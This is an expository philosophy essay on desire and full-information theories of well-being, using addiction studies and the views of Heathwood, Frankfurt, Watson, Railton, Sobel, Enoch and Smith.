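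Their theory doesn't explain all drug use. They accept that many people take drugs to relieve distress or fit in with friends, and that only 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted. Other researchers still think that escaping distress is the main motive in addiction. You therefore can't tell just from seeing a man buy heroin whether he expects pleasure, fears withdrawal or has just passed a street corner that reminds him of the drug.

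### Working for morphine without reporting an effect

Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991), in *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, tested whether people would work for a drug they did not report liking. Once each weekday, five volunteers who had formerly injected heroin could each earn an injection into a muscle by pressing a lever 3,000 times. A light flashed briefly after every 100 presses. The researchers offered each dose for a week and recorded what the volunteers felt.

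| Injection | Volunteers who kept working for it | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | The work was not sustained | The basis for comparison |
| 3.75 mg of morphine | 4 of 5 | No difference from placebo |
| 7.5 mg and 15 mg | 5 of 5 | Inconsistent effects |
| 30 mg | 5 of 5 | Liking, and recognising the drug as "dope" |

Lamb and colleagues concluded that a drug's power to keep people working for it does not always depend on the pleasure they report. But five people are a very small sample, and the volunteers might have felt slightly better after the lowest dose without noticing enough of a difference to report it on a questionnaire.

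Robinson and Berridge also describe a study of cocaine users that makes the result harder to dismiss. The users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They insisted that both were placebo and that they were trying each equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more. They seem to have been wrong both about what they were choosing and about what they would get from it. This supports Leibniz's suggestion that people can be wrong even about their raw desires.

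### Desires that attract and desires that only move

To deny that the low dose benefited the volunteers, a desire theorist needs a reason to exclude whatever kept them pressing the lever. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, offers one by distinguishing two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they tend to try to get, and by definition they most want the option they would choose. In the other sense, people want only what genuinely attracts them, and they view the prospect of it with some pleasure or enthusiasm. Someone who spends a sunny afternoon with a gloomy friend out of duty wants, in the behavioural sense, to go, though only a walk in the country attracts him. Heathwood argues that satisfying a desire is good for a person only if the desire involves genuine attraction.

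Heathwood tests his account on an example of Parfit's. Someone injects you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with a strong desire for another injection. You have plenty of the drug, and neither the desire nor the injection feels pleasant or painful, though the desire would become very painful if you left it unsatisfied for an hour. You now satisfy one more strong desire every day, but your life seems no better. Warren Quinn described a similar case, a man in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. Heathwood's account implies that neither person benefits, because what they do doesn't appeal to them.

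If the injection appealed to you and had no bad effects, Heathwood would say the drug made your life better, even if you wished you weren't addicted. He compares this to introducing a friend to a new food or hobby. The comparison is less strange than it sounds. People fear addiction mostly because of the illness, the expense and the damage to everything else they care about, and Parfit's example leaves these out.

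Heathwood also considers a smoker who spends a month resisting almost constant cravings. He chooses not to smoke, so at every moment he gets what he most wants in the behavioural sense, but he has a terrible month. Heathwood explains that the smoker is attracted to cigarettes but not to abstaining. If the smoker died of an unrelated aneurysm at the end of the month, he would have been better off smoking. If he lives, he may satisfy enough later desires to make the month worthwhile.

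The account is less convincing when a drug cue affects attraction itself. Suppose a former smoker smells smoke at a party, finds the thought of a cigarette irresistible, lights one and feels nothing. She got what attracted her, though Heathwood could answer that she really wanted the pleasure she expected and didn't get. But Robinson and Berridge think that some addicts feel intense urges for drugs they no longer expect to enjoy much. Heathwood would then have to say either that satisfying such an urge is good for them or that the urge isn't genuine attraction. The second answer seems better, but it makes genuine attraction depend largely on expected pleasure. Heathwood himself connects attraction closely with pleasure, since he holds that being attracted to something while believing it is happening amounts to taking pleasure in it.

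Heathwood's view also implies that nothing could be good for a being that pursued goals without any attraction to them. He uses the chess computer Deep Blue as a model of such a being and accepts that winning would not benefit a being like that. A severely depressed woman is a harder case. Nothing appeals to her, but she keeps in touch with her sister because she thinks she should. Heathwood can say that this will benefit her if she recovers and enjoys her sister's company again. If she never recovers, he has to say that staying in touch did her no good in itself, which some people will find hard to believe.

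### The desire a person wants to have

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) compares addicts by their attitudes towards their own desires. A desire to take a drug is first-order, and a desire to have or lack another desire is second-order. Frankfurt uses "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he wants to act on the desire to abstain. His willing addict is glad to be addicted. According to the teaching notes *Frankfurt's Theory*, if his desire to abstain ever took over, he would do whatever was necessary to regain his desire for the drug. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which of his desires moves him.

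Frankfurt was writing about freedom and responsibility, not about what is good for people. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, explains that the examples matter to that debate because both men lack control over what they do, but only the willing addict expresses himself in taking the drug. Someone could use the same idea to decide which addict the drug is good for. Abstaining would then be good for the unwilling addict because he identifies with his desire to abstain. Locke's drunkard, who keeps resolving to stop, would be an unwilling addict too.

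The proposal does not cover the wanton, who has never formed a view about his craving. If heroin is killing him, it is surely still bad for him. The proposal also gives too much weight to the willing addict's approval of his addiction. He may be glad to be addicted because he thinks the drug helps him write songs, when he has written nothing good since he started taking it.

Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) raises a more basic objection, that a second-order desire is still only a desire. It gives the person one more competing desire without explaining why that one should be more truly his own than the others. If it needs support from a third-order desire, that desire will need support too. Frankfurt answers that a person can commit himself so decisively to a first-order desire that no further question arises. But an addict can also commit himself decisively to a foolish idea and be wrong even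 though he refuses to ask further questions.

Second-order desires can come from dubious sources too. A trainee lawyer might wish that she enjoyed working eighty hours a week, because her colleagues admire people who do. This is a desire about her desires, but it may be only the itch for honour that Locke thought people pick up from fashion and example. It is hard to see why it should count for more than her first-order desire to have dinner with her friends.

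### Values and cravings

Watson himself proposes looking at what a person values, that is, what they think is good or worthwhile. He holds that valuing something involves wanting it, but that people can want things without valuing them. For example, a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, while seeing nothing good in doing so, not even a small good that other reasons outweigh.

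"What a person most wants" can mean either what they desire most strongly or what they value most. Watson distinguishes the two by the source of the desire rather than its object, since someone may want to eat because they are hungry or because they think they need the nourishment. Hunger, anger and fear produce desires that can persist regardless of what the person thinks is good.

Watson adds that even a desire someone doesn't value can give them a reason to act, if leaving it unsatisfied would make them suffer. But this is only a reason to be rid of the desire, and a tranquilliser or a cold shower might do as well as satisfying it. This helps distinguish two people who give up drinking. One loves wine but gives it up for the sake of his liver, and he loses something he values. The other sees nothing good in drinking and only wants the craving to stop, so if a pill removed it, he would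 not feel he had lost anything.

This explains conflicts like the unwilling addict's better than Frankfurt's account does, because a judgement that sobriety is worthwhile is more than another urge. But it creates a difficulty for the view that a person's attitudes *make* things good for them. A man who values sobriety thinks it is already good, and he may be wrong. Aristotle's objection to desire theories applies more strongly to valuing, which, unlike craving, is an opinion about what is good. So a person's values are better understood as evidence of what is good for them than as the source of it.

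What a person values is sometimes poor evidence of what is good for him. Watson imagines a man who thinks that his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no reason to act on them. He contrasts this man with a celibate who thinks that sex has some value but that abstinence will make his own life more fulfilling. Watson's point is that a person can be estranged from a lasting desire, and this doesn't depend on whether the first man is right about the devil, though that matters a great deal to what is good for him.

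### When the impulse is the better guide

Nomy Arpaly's *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment* (2000) describes people whose considered judgement is worse than the impulse they follow. In one example, Emily has always thought she should take a doctorate in chemistry, but as time passes she becomes restless and sad and loses the will to study. Her feelings are a response to good evidence that the course doesn't suit her, though she has not put this evidence together. One day she quits on impulse and thinks she is being irrational. Arpaly argues that leaving is more rational than staying would have been.

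Arpaly also discusses Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, an escaped slave, but can't do it. Huck's feelings for Jim guide him better than the principles he has learned. His case concerns what is morally right rather than what is good for him, but it shows the same failure of judgement.

Watson could reply that he was explaining how people fail to do what they value, not claiming that their values are always correct. That is a fair defence of his account of freedom, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use valuing to find out what is good for Emily. Locke might say that she has not examined her life properly, since a due examination would have included her own unhappiness. This seems right, but Emily may have thought hard about her career for years, and people can't always tell whether they have examined their own choices enough.

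Arpaly's cases don't show that a craving is as trustworthy as Emily's restlessness. Emily's days make her unhappy, and if she came to enjoy the laboratory, her restlessness would presumably fade. A sensitised craving can return whenever a person sees a cue, even if the drug has only caused them trouble for years. An impulse is a better guide when it would change with how the person's life was going.

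Judgements about drugs can fail this test too. Suppose a woman recovering from surgery refuses morphine because she believes that anyone who takes it will become an addict. Robinson and Berridge report that fewer than 4 per cent of people who take prescribed opioids for pain go on to use them problematically. If she later asks for morphine because she is in great pain, she may think she has given in to weakness, but unless she has some special reason to worry, she is probably better off taking it. A rule that always favoured her values over her desires would leave her in pain needlessly.

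### Addiction as a rational plan

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) explains addiction without any conflict between desire and judgement. The two economists assume that people consider the future effects of a drug before taking it and choose the plan that gives them the most total utility, with later utility counting for less at a constant rate. In simplified form, a person's utility at each moment depends on how much of the drug they take now, *c*, how much else they consume, and a stock of past use, *S*. The stock grows with use and wears off at a rate *δ*:

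d*S*/d*t* = *c* − *δS*

A harmful addiction needs two conditions. A larger stock makes the person worse off, and it also increases the benefit of taking a little more. An example with two years and invented numbers shows how this works:

| | Utility of smoking this year | Utility of not smoking |
|---|---|---|
| No habit | 1 | 0 |
| A habit from last year | −3 | −8 |

The habit makes a man worse off whether or not he smokes, but it raises what he gains by smoking from 1 to 5. If he starts this year, he will do best to smoke next year as well. If he gives next year a weight of *w*, starting now is worth 1 − 3*w* to him, and waiting to smoke for the first time next year is worth *w*. So he starts if 1 − 3*w* is greater than *w*, that is, if *w* is below a quarter. He might be unhappy next year and still be right, by his own standards, to go on smoking, because stopping would make him unhappier.

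Suppose the government announces a tax that will cost smokers 2 units next year. A man with a habit would still smoke next year, since smoking would give him −5 and abstaining −8, but a man without one would not. For a man who has not yet started, starting this year is worth 1 − 5*w* and waiting is worth 0, so he starts only if *w* is below a fifth. Someone whose *w* is between a fifth and a quarter will therefore refuse a cigarette this year because of next year's tax.

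People respond to prices in roughly this way. Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy's *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (1994) found that Americans smoked less when future prices were higher, and that a lasting price rise reduced smoking almost twice as much in the long run as at first. Opioid users respond to money too. In *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers*, Heishman, Schuh and Schuster let people work for morphine or for money. When they raised the payment to $2 for each completed task, participants worked less for the lowest dose that had kept them working, but no less for the highest.

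These results count against the idea that addicts have no choice at all. They are weaker evidence that addicts choose what is best for them, because Robinson and Berridge also expect addicts to respond to incentives. They describe addiction as a motivational compulsion, which acts on people's choices rather than bypassing them, and compare it with starvation. A starving man might leave a loaf alone if someone threatened to shoot him, but that wouldn't make his hunger ordinary. An addict might also resist many times before giving in. If a former smoker had a 99 per cent chance of resisting each of 100 separate temptations, he would have only about a 37 per cent chance of resisting them all. If he lapsed once, that would be weak evidence that he had decided smoking was worth it.

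The volunteers who worked for low doses of morphine pose another problem for Becker and Murphy. If utility means something people feel, the volunteers reported no gain in it that could explain 3,000 lever presses. If it means whatever a person's choices maximise, the volunteers gained utility by definition, but it doesn't follow that the injections were good for them. Heathwood points out that economists favour the choice-based idea of desire partly because choices are easy to measure, which is no reason to think it is the right account of well-being.

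The model does suit some people. A man who enjoys smoking, knows the risks and has never wished to stop may be following the kind of plan that Becker and Murphy describe. The model may also suit some of the many people who abuse drugs in their teens or twenties and stop on their own by their thirties or forties, perhaps because a job or a child has given them more to lose. It explains less well why a smoker would ask his wife to hide his cigarettes and not to give them back even if he begs, since someone who expected to keep to his own plan would have no reason to make it harder to change.

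## What a person would want with full information

A smoker who asks his wife to hide his cigarettes expects to want one later and does not want to act on that desire. A person's values may not settle what is good for them either, as when Emily spent years valuing a doctorate that didn't suit her. Many philosophers have therefore turned to full-information accounts, which rely on the desires a person would have if they knew more. People can examine a desire as Locke proposed before they leave for the tavern, but the modern accounts describe ideal conditions that nobody ever meets.

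### From Mill's judges to Brandt's therapy

John Stuart Mill argues in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both prefer it, apart from any feeling that they morally ought to. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, restates the idea as a test for a single person. If someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, and not for moral reasons, that option does more for their well-being, whatever else is true of either.

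These versions can conflict. Suppose a woman knows both opera and darts and prefers darts. Most of Mill's judges might prefer opera, which would make opera the more desirable pleasure, but in Sobel's version darts would be more desirable for her because she prefers it.

Henry Sidgwick considers two definitions in *The Methods of Ethics* (I.ix). The first defines a thing as desirable to the extent that a person would desire it if they thought they could get it and had a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having it. The forecast must be emotional because a man thinking of becoming a father may know that he will sleep five hours a night without knowing how that feels in the third month. The second defines a person's good on the whole as what they would now desire and seek if they accurately foresaw, and adequately imagined, all the consequences of every course open to them.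 A glass of wine that tastes just as the drinker expected may be desirable by the first definition but not part of his good on the whole, because it will give him a headache.

The American philosopher Richard Brandt replaced the forecast with a procedure. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy" or arise from it. The person does this without a therapist, by repeatedly calling the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time, and letting it affect the desire.

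*Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) recounts Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles, who should ask whether he would prefer the new post after repeatedly confronting his desires with the facts. If the only thing against the move is a dislike of Los Angeles that he picked up from his parents, he would picture the real city whenever he felt that dislike. If the dislike faded, it would no longer count against the job.

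### Railton's advisor

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, compares wanting with tasting. Sugar is sweet to someone because of facts about sugar and about that person, and similar facts explain why a person wants a thing. But people often want things out of ignorance or confusion, so he does not let their present wants settle what is good for them. His definition has several steps:

1. Take an actual person, A, and add full information about A's body, mind, abilities, circumstances and history, and about the laws of nature. Add unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and remove any fault in choosing means to ends. The result is A+.
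2. Ask A+ what he would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if he were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances.
3. The facts about A that would lead A+ to his answer give A an *objective interest* in the thing.
4. Something is good for A, in the non-moral sense, if and only if it would satisfy an objective interest of A.

Railton illustrates this with Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country. Lonnie craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar and he wants to settle his stomach. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of him, knows that he is dehydrated as well as homesick, which travellers often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make both his stomach and his dehydration worse, while clear fluids would soon help his body and ease his homesickness. Lonnie-Plus also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find the fluids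 and what would happen if he went without them. He would therefore want himself, if he were in Lonnie's place, to want clear fluids, or at least to drink them. So on Railton's account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie and milk is not, even though milk is what he wants.

Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state but wants clear fluids and drinks them. He perks up while Lonnie stays listless. Both men did what they wanted, so the difference must lie in how well their wants matched their interests, though Tad may just have been lucky. Convincing himself that he needed milk would not have helped Lonnie, because he would still have felt ill afterwards. The case is a counterexample to the no-error thesis that does not rely on higher pleasures or heaven.

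Railton keeps the variation thesis, since he does not assume that everyone has the same interests, though he expects people to have similar interests where they and their situations are alike. He also holds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie, including his present tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, and not because Lonnie-Plus wishes him to have them. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to a physicist who knows everything relevant about a sample of uranium and gives a certain rate of decay a probability of one fifth. Her judgement reflects a probability that is set by the laws of physics.

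### Why the informed self has to give advice

What is good for Lonnie can't simply be whatever Lonnie-Plus wants for himself. A guidebook may be good for Lonnie, but Lonnie-Plus has no use for one because he already knows the town. Railton makes the same point about knowledge in general: A+ doesn't want any more of it because he already has it all, but he may well want A to seek some. Similarly, a woman who reads no Russian may do best with a good translation of Chekhov, but her informed self would have no use for it because she reads the original with ease.

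Asking what an informed self would advise also helps with Locke's drunkard, who might think everything over and still want the wine most. His informed self can want him to stay at home without feeling his thirst. Railton says only that someone vividly convinced of such advice would feel it as "a count against acting upon the desire", not that it would remove the thirst. The drunkard already feels something like this when he promises himself that tonight is the last time.

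But Railton concedes that A+, the fully informed advisor, may find it psychologically impossible to set aside his own desires completely when he imagines being A, the ordinary person. Railton treats this as a measurement problem, like the one that arises when a survey's questions change people's preferences.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, suggests the grimmer possibility that the advisor might despise his ordinary self and wish him dead, much as some people say they would rather die than live with a severe brain injury. Gwern's online outline of the paper, *Against utilitarianism*, dismisses this possibility on the grounds that it treats an ideal judge as if it were human. That objection would be fair for some ideal judges, but Railton's advisor is a human being with added powers, so we should expect him to have human reactions.

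Lonnie-Plus may also know things he could not convey to Lonnie. Suppose he knows that the stranger at the corner table would become Lonnie's closest friend. Lonnie has no reason to want that table rather than another. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, holds that an informed self cannot want someone to have a desire that would be irrational for them, so what he can reliably convey limits what he can advise. Railton may be able to answer this, because A+ may say what A should *seek* rather than what A should want. Lonnie could sit at the corner table because he likes the lamp and still gain a friend.

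### Whether anyone could know every life

To rank all the lives open to a person, an advisor has to know what each would be like to live. Sobel concluded in 1994 that this makes the full-information approach "unworkable". His argument examines the ways the advisor might learn what each life is like.

A person might rely on reports of the lives he could lead, but then he would miss whatever only experience can reveal. He might live them one after another and remember them all, but then the earlier lives would affect how he experienced the later ones. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who has already had many kisses cannot experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone would. Or he might forget each life before he began the next, but according to *Against utilitarianism*, his judgements at different times may then conflict. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel concludes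 that the limits the account removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering character. Norlin (1995), who reviewed the paper, explains her point with ice cream. A person can try liquorice and peach and compare them, because eating either one doesn't change their tastes. But choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means deciding which sensibilities to cultivate and which to suppress. Ordinary people can fully appreciate one of these lives only if they are already a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that he had no personality of his own on which to base a preference.

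Norlin thinks this makes such a being perplexing to imagine but doesn't show that it is impossible. *Against utilitarianism* reports an argument from a thesis that an advisor with enough memory could appreciate different points of view. A man who was painfully shy at fifteen and is at ease at forty knows something about both. But he may remember the shyness as sillier than it felt at the time, and the advisor would have the same difficulty with every life except the last one he lived.

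Another reply is to give up the demand for a perfect ranking. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis the same outline describes, proposes that an advisor compare lives in pairs, and holds that the result should be accurate even if it isn't perfectly precise. This seems right for many comparisons. Nobody needs to have spent twenty years in solitary confinement to know that a life among friends would be better for almost anyone. An advisor might be unable to tell a woman whether to choose law or medicine, but that doesn't affect Lonnie's case.

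Norlin also points out that Rosati's arguments apply only if full information means everything there is to know. An account could instead define it as everything the person is capable of knowing. Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free from emotional distress and aware of the information available.

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, warned that limiting full information to the science of a person's own day would make their good depend implausibly on when they lived. If Lonnie had lived in a century when nobody understood dehydration, his best-informed self might have recommended the milk, even though it would have made him just as ill then as now.

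### Whether the person would care

Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and that even an advisor who knew everything might care about other things. Norlin gives the case of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how much this hurts them, the advisor has to empathise with them, and may then want her to stop. If she has no empathy herself, she may not care what the advisor wants. Similarly, a woman who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would like her to.

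The pie is a poor example against Railton, whose advisor has to consider her tastes as they are and so would not recommend it. The blunt woman is a harder case. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati that a person's ideals are part of what motivates them. If the woman admires tact in other people, she has some reason of her own to listen. If she would stay proud of her bluntness whatever she learned about her friends, she may not mind losing them, even if the advisor warns her that she will.

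### Order, presentation and spoiled enthusiasms

Railton argues that there are definite facts about what A+ would want. People can often say how a desire would change if one belief changed. For instance, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. Full information is a large change of belief, but a long series of small changes could add up to it.

This works only if the order of the changes makes no difference, which Railton calls "a big 'if'". The order often does seem to matter. A girl who reads about slaughterhouses before she has tasted steak may never want any. Her brother, who reads the same book after eating steak for twenty years, may go on eating it. They have learned the same facts from the book but end up with different desires. Ten pieces of information can be learned in 3,628,800 orders, and an advisor who tried them all would still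 have to try them in some sequence, which could itself affect what he ended up wanting.

Sobel describes how expert ice cream testers deal with this. They clean the palate between flavours and change the order from one session to the next. But a person comparing whole lives could remove the influence of one life on the next only by forgetting it, which brings back the trouble with the forgetful advisor.

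Railton allows that A+ may find several sets of wants equally appealing, so that a person has several equally good options. But if the answer depends on the order, the options aren't tied. A free pudding would break a tie in favour of the steak, but it would not settle the girl's choice. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* draws a better conclusion: when equally well-informed selves recommend different lives, neither life is better, and the two are not equally good. He compares such cases to borderline baldness, which no definition needs to settle.

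Another objection, associated with Velleman, is that the result of Brandt's test depends on how someone presents the facts, which the facts themselves don't determine. Brandt wants people to represent the facts vividly, but there can be more than one vivid way to do so. A student who is thinking of becoming a surgeon might watch a film of an operation, or spend a week with a patient who can walk again because of one. Both are vivid and neither misleads her, but the film might put her off becoming a surgeon, while the week with the patient might persuade her to become one.

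One answer is that information about an option should be presented in a way that matches what living it would be like. A surgeon spends her days in the operating theatre, so a student considering surgery should watch a film of an operation. That helps if she wants to know what she would enjoy, but less if she mainly wants her patients to recover, because she will never see most of their recovery.

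Full knowledge would also spoil some pleasures. A football supporter who has recorded a match wants to watch it because he doesn't know the score. His informed self knows the score and doesn't want to watch. But he can see that watching would make a good evening for someone who doesn't know it, so Railton's version gives the right answer.

A more difficult case is an amateur poet who writes every morning because he wrongly believes that people will read his poems in a hundred years. If he repeatedly pictured his poems going unread, he might lose his enthusiasm, and Brandt's test would then count it as irrational, although it makes him happy and harms nobody. An advisor could want him to go on writing and never find out. But a critic may feel that the advisor has settled for less than the poet wanted, because he wanted readers and not just the happiness of mistakenly expecting them.

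### Why correct desires at all?

These difficulties all concern how to correct a desire. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks what could justify correcting one if desire is what makes things good. In an example of his that Sobel quotes, it makes sense to check a watch's battery before trusting the reading, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the reading determined the time, a watch with a weak battery would be as accurate as any other. Similarly, people who use more information to improve a desire seem to be treating it as a way to detect what is good rather than as the source of the good.

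Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that idealised desires give the right answers. He replies that a philosopher could construct many theories to fit those answers, so a good fit is not enough. He also denies that idealising is justified by people's habit of imagining an option in detail before they decide whether it is good for them. He thinks they do this because they believe, perhaps falsely, in values that exist independently of their desires. He makes an exception for philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value. Everyone else can give a reason for relying on actual desires, which give hopeless answers, but not for relying on idealised desires, which give better ones.

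In 2009 Sobel defended the idealisation. He still considered his 1994 objections serious, but thought informed-desire accounts the most plausible available. He agreed with Enoch that the information serves to reveal existing facts, but held that these facts are about what an option would be like, not whether it is good. When experts prepare a taster's palate, they try to show her what each flavour is like, and they need no prior opinion about which one she ought to prefer.

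Sobel bases his demand for an accurate forecast on the idea of desire itself. A woman might desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. In one sense she wants to marry him, but she is attracted to a marriage she has imagined, and she would not want the real one if she saw it clearly. Sobel concludes that informed desires are more genuinely *for* their objects. Someone who thinks that wanting a thing makes it good for a person therefore has a reason to ask whether that thing is really what the person wants.

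Enoch also argues that only actual desires can connect a person with their good, because the theory began from the thought that a person's good has to suit them as they are. Sobel answers that people don't feel estranged from a dish just because they haven't tried it. Visitors ask locals where to eat, and it would be odd for them to refuse the advice because the resulting desires would not be their own. Counting every actual desire would also include desires a person already feels estranged from, such as the craving of Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

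This is a good reason to discount the bride's desire, but a weaker reason to count desires that nobody has. Sobel supposes that he would love pineapple if he tasted it, but has no desire to taste it, so he has no mistaken desire to correct. Pineapple seems to be good for him because of how he would react to it, and a hedonist will say that the relevant reaction is his enjoyment. Sobel's reason also conflicts with the advisor's kindness to the poet, because the poet's enthusiasm is for poems with a future and so isn't genuinely for the ones he writes.

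Some philosophers avoid the question by not idealising people's desires. Bernard Williams described a man who wants to drink from a bottle of petrol because he thinks it contains gin. He wants gin, and is wrong only about where to find it. Donald Hubin accordingly counts only what people actually want for its own sake, and Murphy too abandons hypothetical conditions. On this view, Lonnie's case doesn't require an advisor, because he wants to feel better and is mistaken in thinking milk will help.

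Enoch asks Hubin in turn why only some actual desires should count. A fair answer is that Lonnie loses nothing if he recovers without the milk. But the view cannot account for the bride, who wants to marry her sweetheart for its own sake and is still making a mistake. Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

### How much to correct

If only facts and logic can correct desires, some desires that look bad for a person will remain. Brandt accepts this, and in a passage that *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes, he calls a desire irrational "only to the extent that repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it". Two heroin users might picture the consequences of the drug every day for a year. One man's craving fades, but the other's stays as strong as ever because his brain has become so sensitive to the drug. By Brandt's test, the first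 man's craving is irrational and the second man's is rational, so a craving can count as rational because it is harder to cure. The second man's other desires may outweigh his craving, but it still counts in favour of taking the drug.

The bias of Parfit's Proximus towards the near would pass as well, since he already knows the facts.

An advisor who doesn't share a craving can recommend against it, but Railton admits that his account may still yield repulsive results. Some people may be "put together" so that unappetising things are essential to their flourishing. He would rather say that a cruel desire is morally bad, or a philistine one aesthetically poor, than insist that satisfying it could never be good for anybody. This seems right about cruelty, but it does not help with the servant who has come to enjoy serving a cruel master. People who pity her think that she is worse off, not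 that her desires are immoral or in bad taste.

A philosopher could exclude such desires by requiring more of the informed self, for instance that it be healthy, mature or self-respecting. But then self-respect counts whether or not the person wants it, and her desires are no longer the only source of her good. Brandt's test may already rely on a standard independent of her desires, since somebody has to decide which information is relevant and when the time is appropriate. The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that his procedure distinguishes psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones.

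Sidgwick saw that his definition of a person's good on the whole stated only a complicated fact about what the person would desire. He thought it closer to common sense to say that a person's good is what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason and they considered only their own existence. For Sidgwick, reason requires equal concern for every part of one's life. Adding this standard, which Proximus's desires don't supply, lets Sidgwick tell Proximus that he is making a mistake.

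Rosati proposes letting people set the standard for themselves. On her view, as Sobel describes it, the standard is what someone would desire under conditions they find authoritative, at least when sober and aware. This resembles Locke's demand that people confess their own mistakes, and it would let the smoker with the hidden cigarettes overrule his evening self. But people can be wrong about whom to trust. Lonnie may trust his grandmother's remedies more than any doctor, and she may be sure that milk helps. A fact about dehydration can correct them both. If the servant knows every fact about her life and still approves of it, however, anyone who thinks she is mistaken has to appeal to a good that does not depend on what she wants.

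## Whether fully informed people would agree

Full information can show that Lonnie was wrong to want milk, but it doesn't follow that two travellers who knew everything would want the same holiday. Someone who hopes to get a common standard out of corrected desires might argue like this:

1. What is good for a person is what that person would want for themselves after ideal reflection.
2. People's present desires can differ from the ones they would have after ideal reflection, so people can be mistaken about their own good.
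3. Ideal reflection would lead everyone to the same desires.
4. So a single standard, based on the desires everyone would have, binds people whatever they want now.

The first two steps compare each person only with a better-informed version of the same person. They imply that reflection would lead each person to some set of desires. The conclusion requires that reflection would lead everybody to the same set, which is a much larger claim. It doesn't follow from the first two steps, just as it doesn't follow from everybody having a mother that one woman is everybody's mother. So the argument depends on premise 3. Locke relied on the promise of heaven to give people with different tastes a common end, and later philosophers have looked for agreement without it.

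### Smith's claim that reasons require agreement

The philosopher Michael Smith defended a version of premise 3 in *The Moral Problem* (1994), though his version concerns reasons for action rather than a person's own good. Hubin (1999) explains in *Converging on values* that Smith separates motivating reasons, which come from the desires people actually have, from normative reasons, which depend on what a fully rational agent would want the actual agent to do.

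For Smith, a fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. He takes these conditions from Bernard Williams and adds that she must not be depressed or apathetic, and must care whether her desires are coherent and justified. None of these conditions specifies what she must end up wanting, so it would be a real discovery if everyone who met them wanted the same things.

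*Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) examines two claims made by Smith. The first is that normative reasons exist only if all fully rational people would converge on the same desires. The second is that we have some grounds for confidence that they would.

Agreement is easy to find if desires are described vaguely enough. Two people might both want to listen to music, though only one wants to hear *Exile on Main Street* very loud. Perhaps every rational person wants to live a good life, but that wouldn't settle the brothers' disagreement about whether to keep a dull job or join a band. Smith needs agreement about specific things, but tastes differ, and nobody expects full information to make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla.

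Smith concedes that people with different tastes can have different reasons. He prefers beer to wine, so he has a reason to order beer, while someone with the opposite taste has a reason to order wine. But Smith treats a person's tastes as part of their circumstances, so he can agree that if he preferred wine, a good local wine bar would give him a reason to go there. Fully rational people could then share the desire "if I preferred wine, let me have wine" even if they drank different things.

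This kind of agreement would refute the no-common-standard thesis but not the variation thesis, because under the shared standard the two drinkers should still go to different bars. Even if Smith were completely right, it would not follow that the same dinners, careers or friendships are good for everybody.

People don't treat all their preferences this way, however. Sobel quotes Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. But Gibbard wants not to be cruel even if he someday wants to be. He calls such unconditional preferences ideals.

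If fully rational people had only tastes, they could all agree to satisfy whatever desires they happened to have, including cruel ones. They could agree on this however much their desires differed. Sobel concludes that Smith needs rational people to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then to have the same ideals.

Smith's claim that fully rational people would agree in their desires covers much more than morality. Some people want to keep dressing well even if they stop caring how they look, while others regard clothes as a matter of taste. A composer might want to go on writing music even if he lost the urge, without thinking his sister irrational for feeling differently about her piano lessons. For Smith to be right, full rationality would have to remove every personal ideal of this kind or give it to everyone, yet neither the composer nor his sister seems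 to have missed any fact.

### Sobel's reply

Smith argues that without convergence people could not disagree about reasons, because each would be talking about something different. If he and you both said "There is a reason to do it", he would mean a reason for him and you would mean a reason for you. Sobel answers that two people can still discuss the same person's reasons. A couple who disagree about whether their son has a reason to study law are disagreeing about what he would want if he deliberated well. One of them may be wrong, just as one of them may be wrong about how red wine affects his body. The same answer works for disagreements about what is good for a person.

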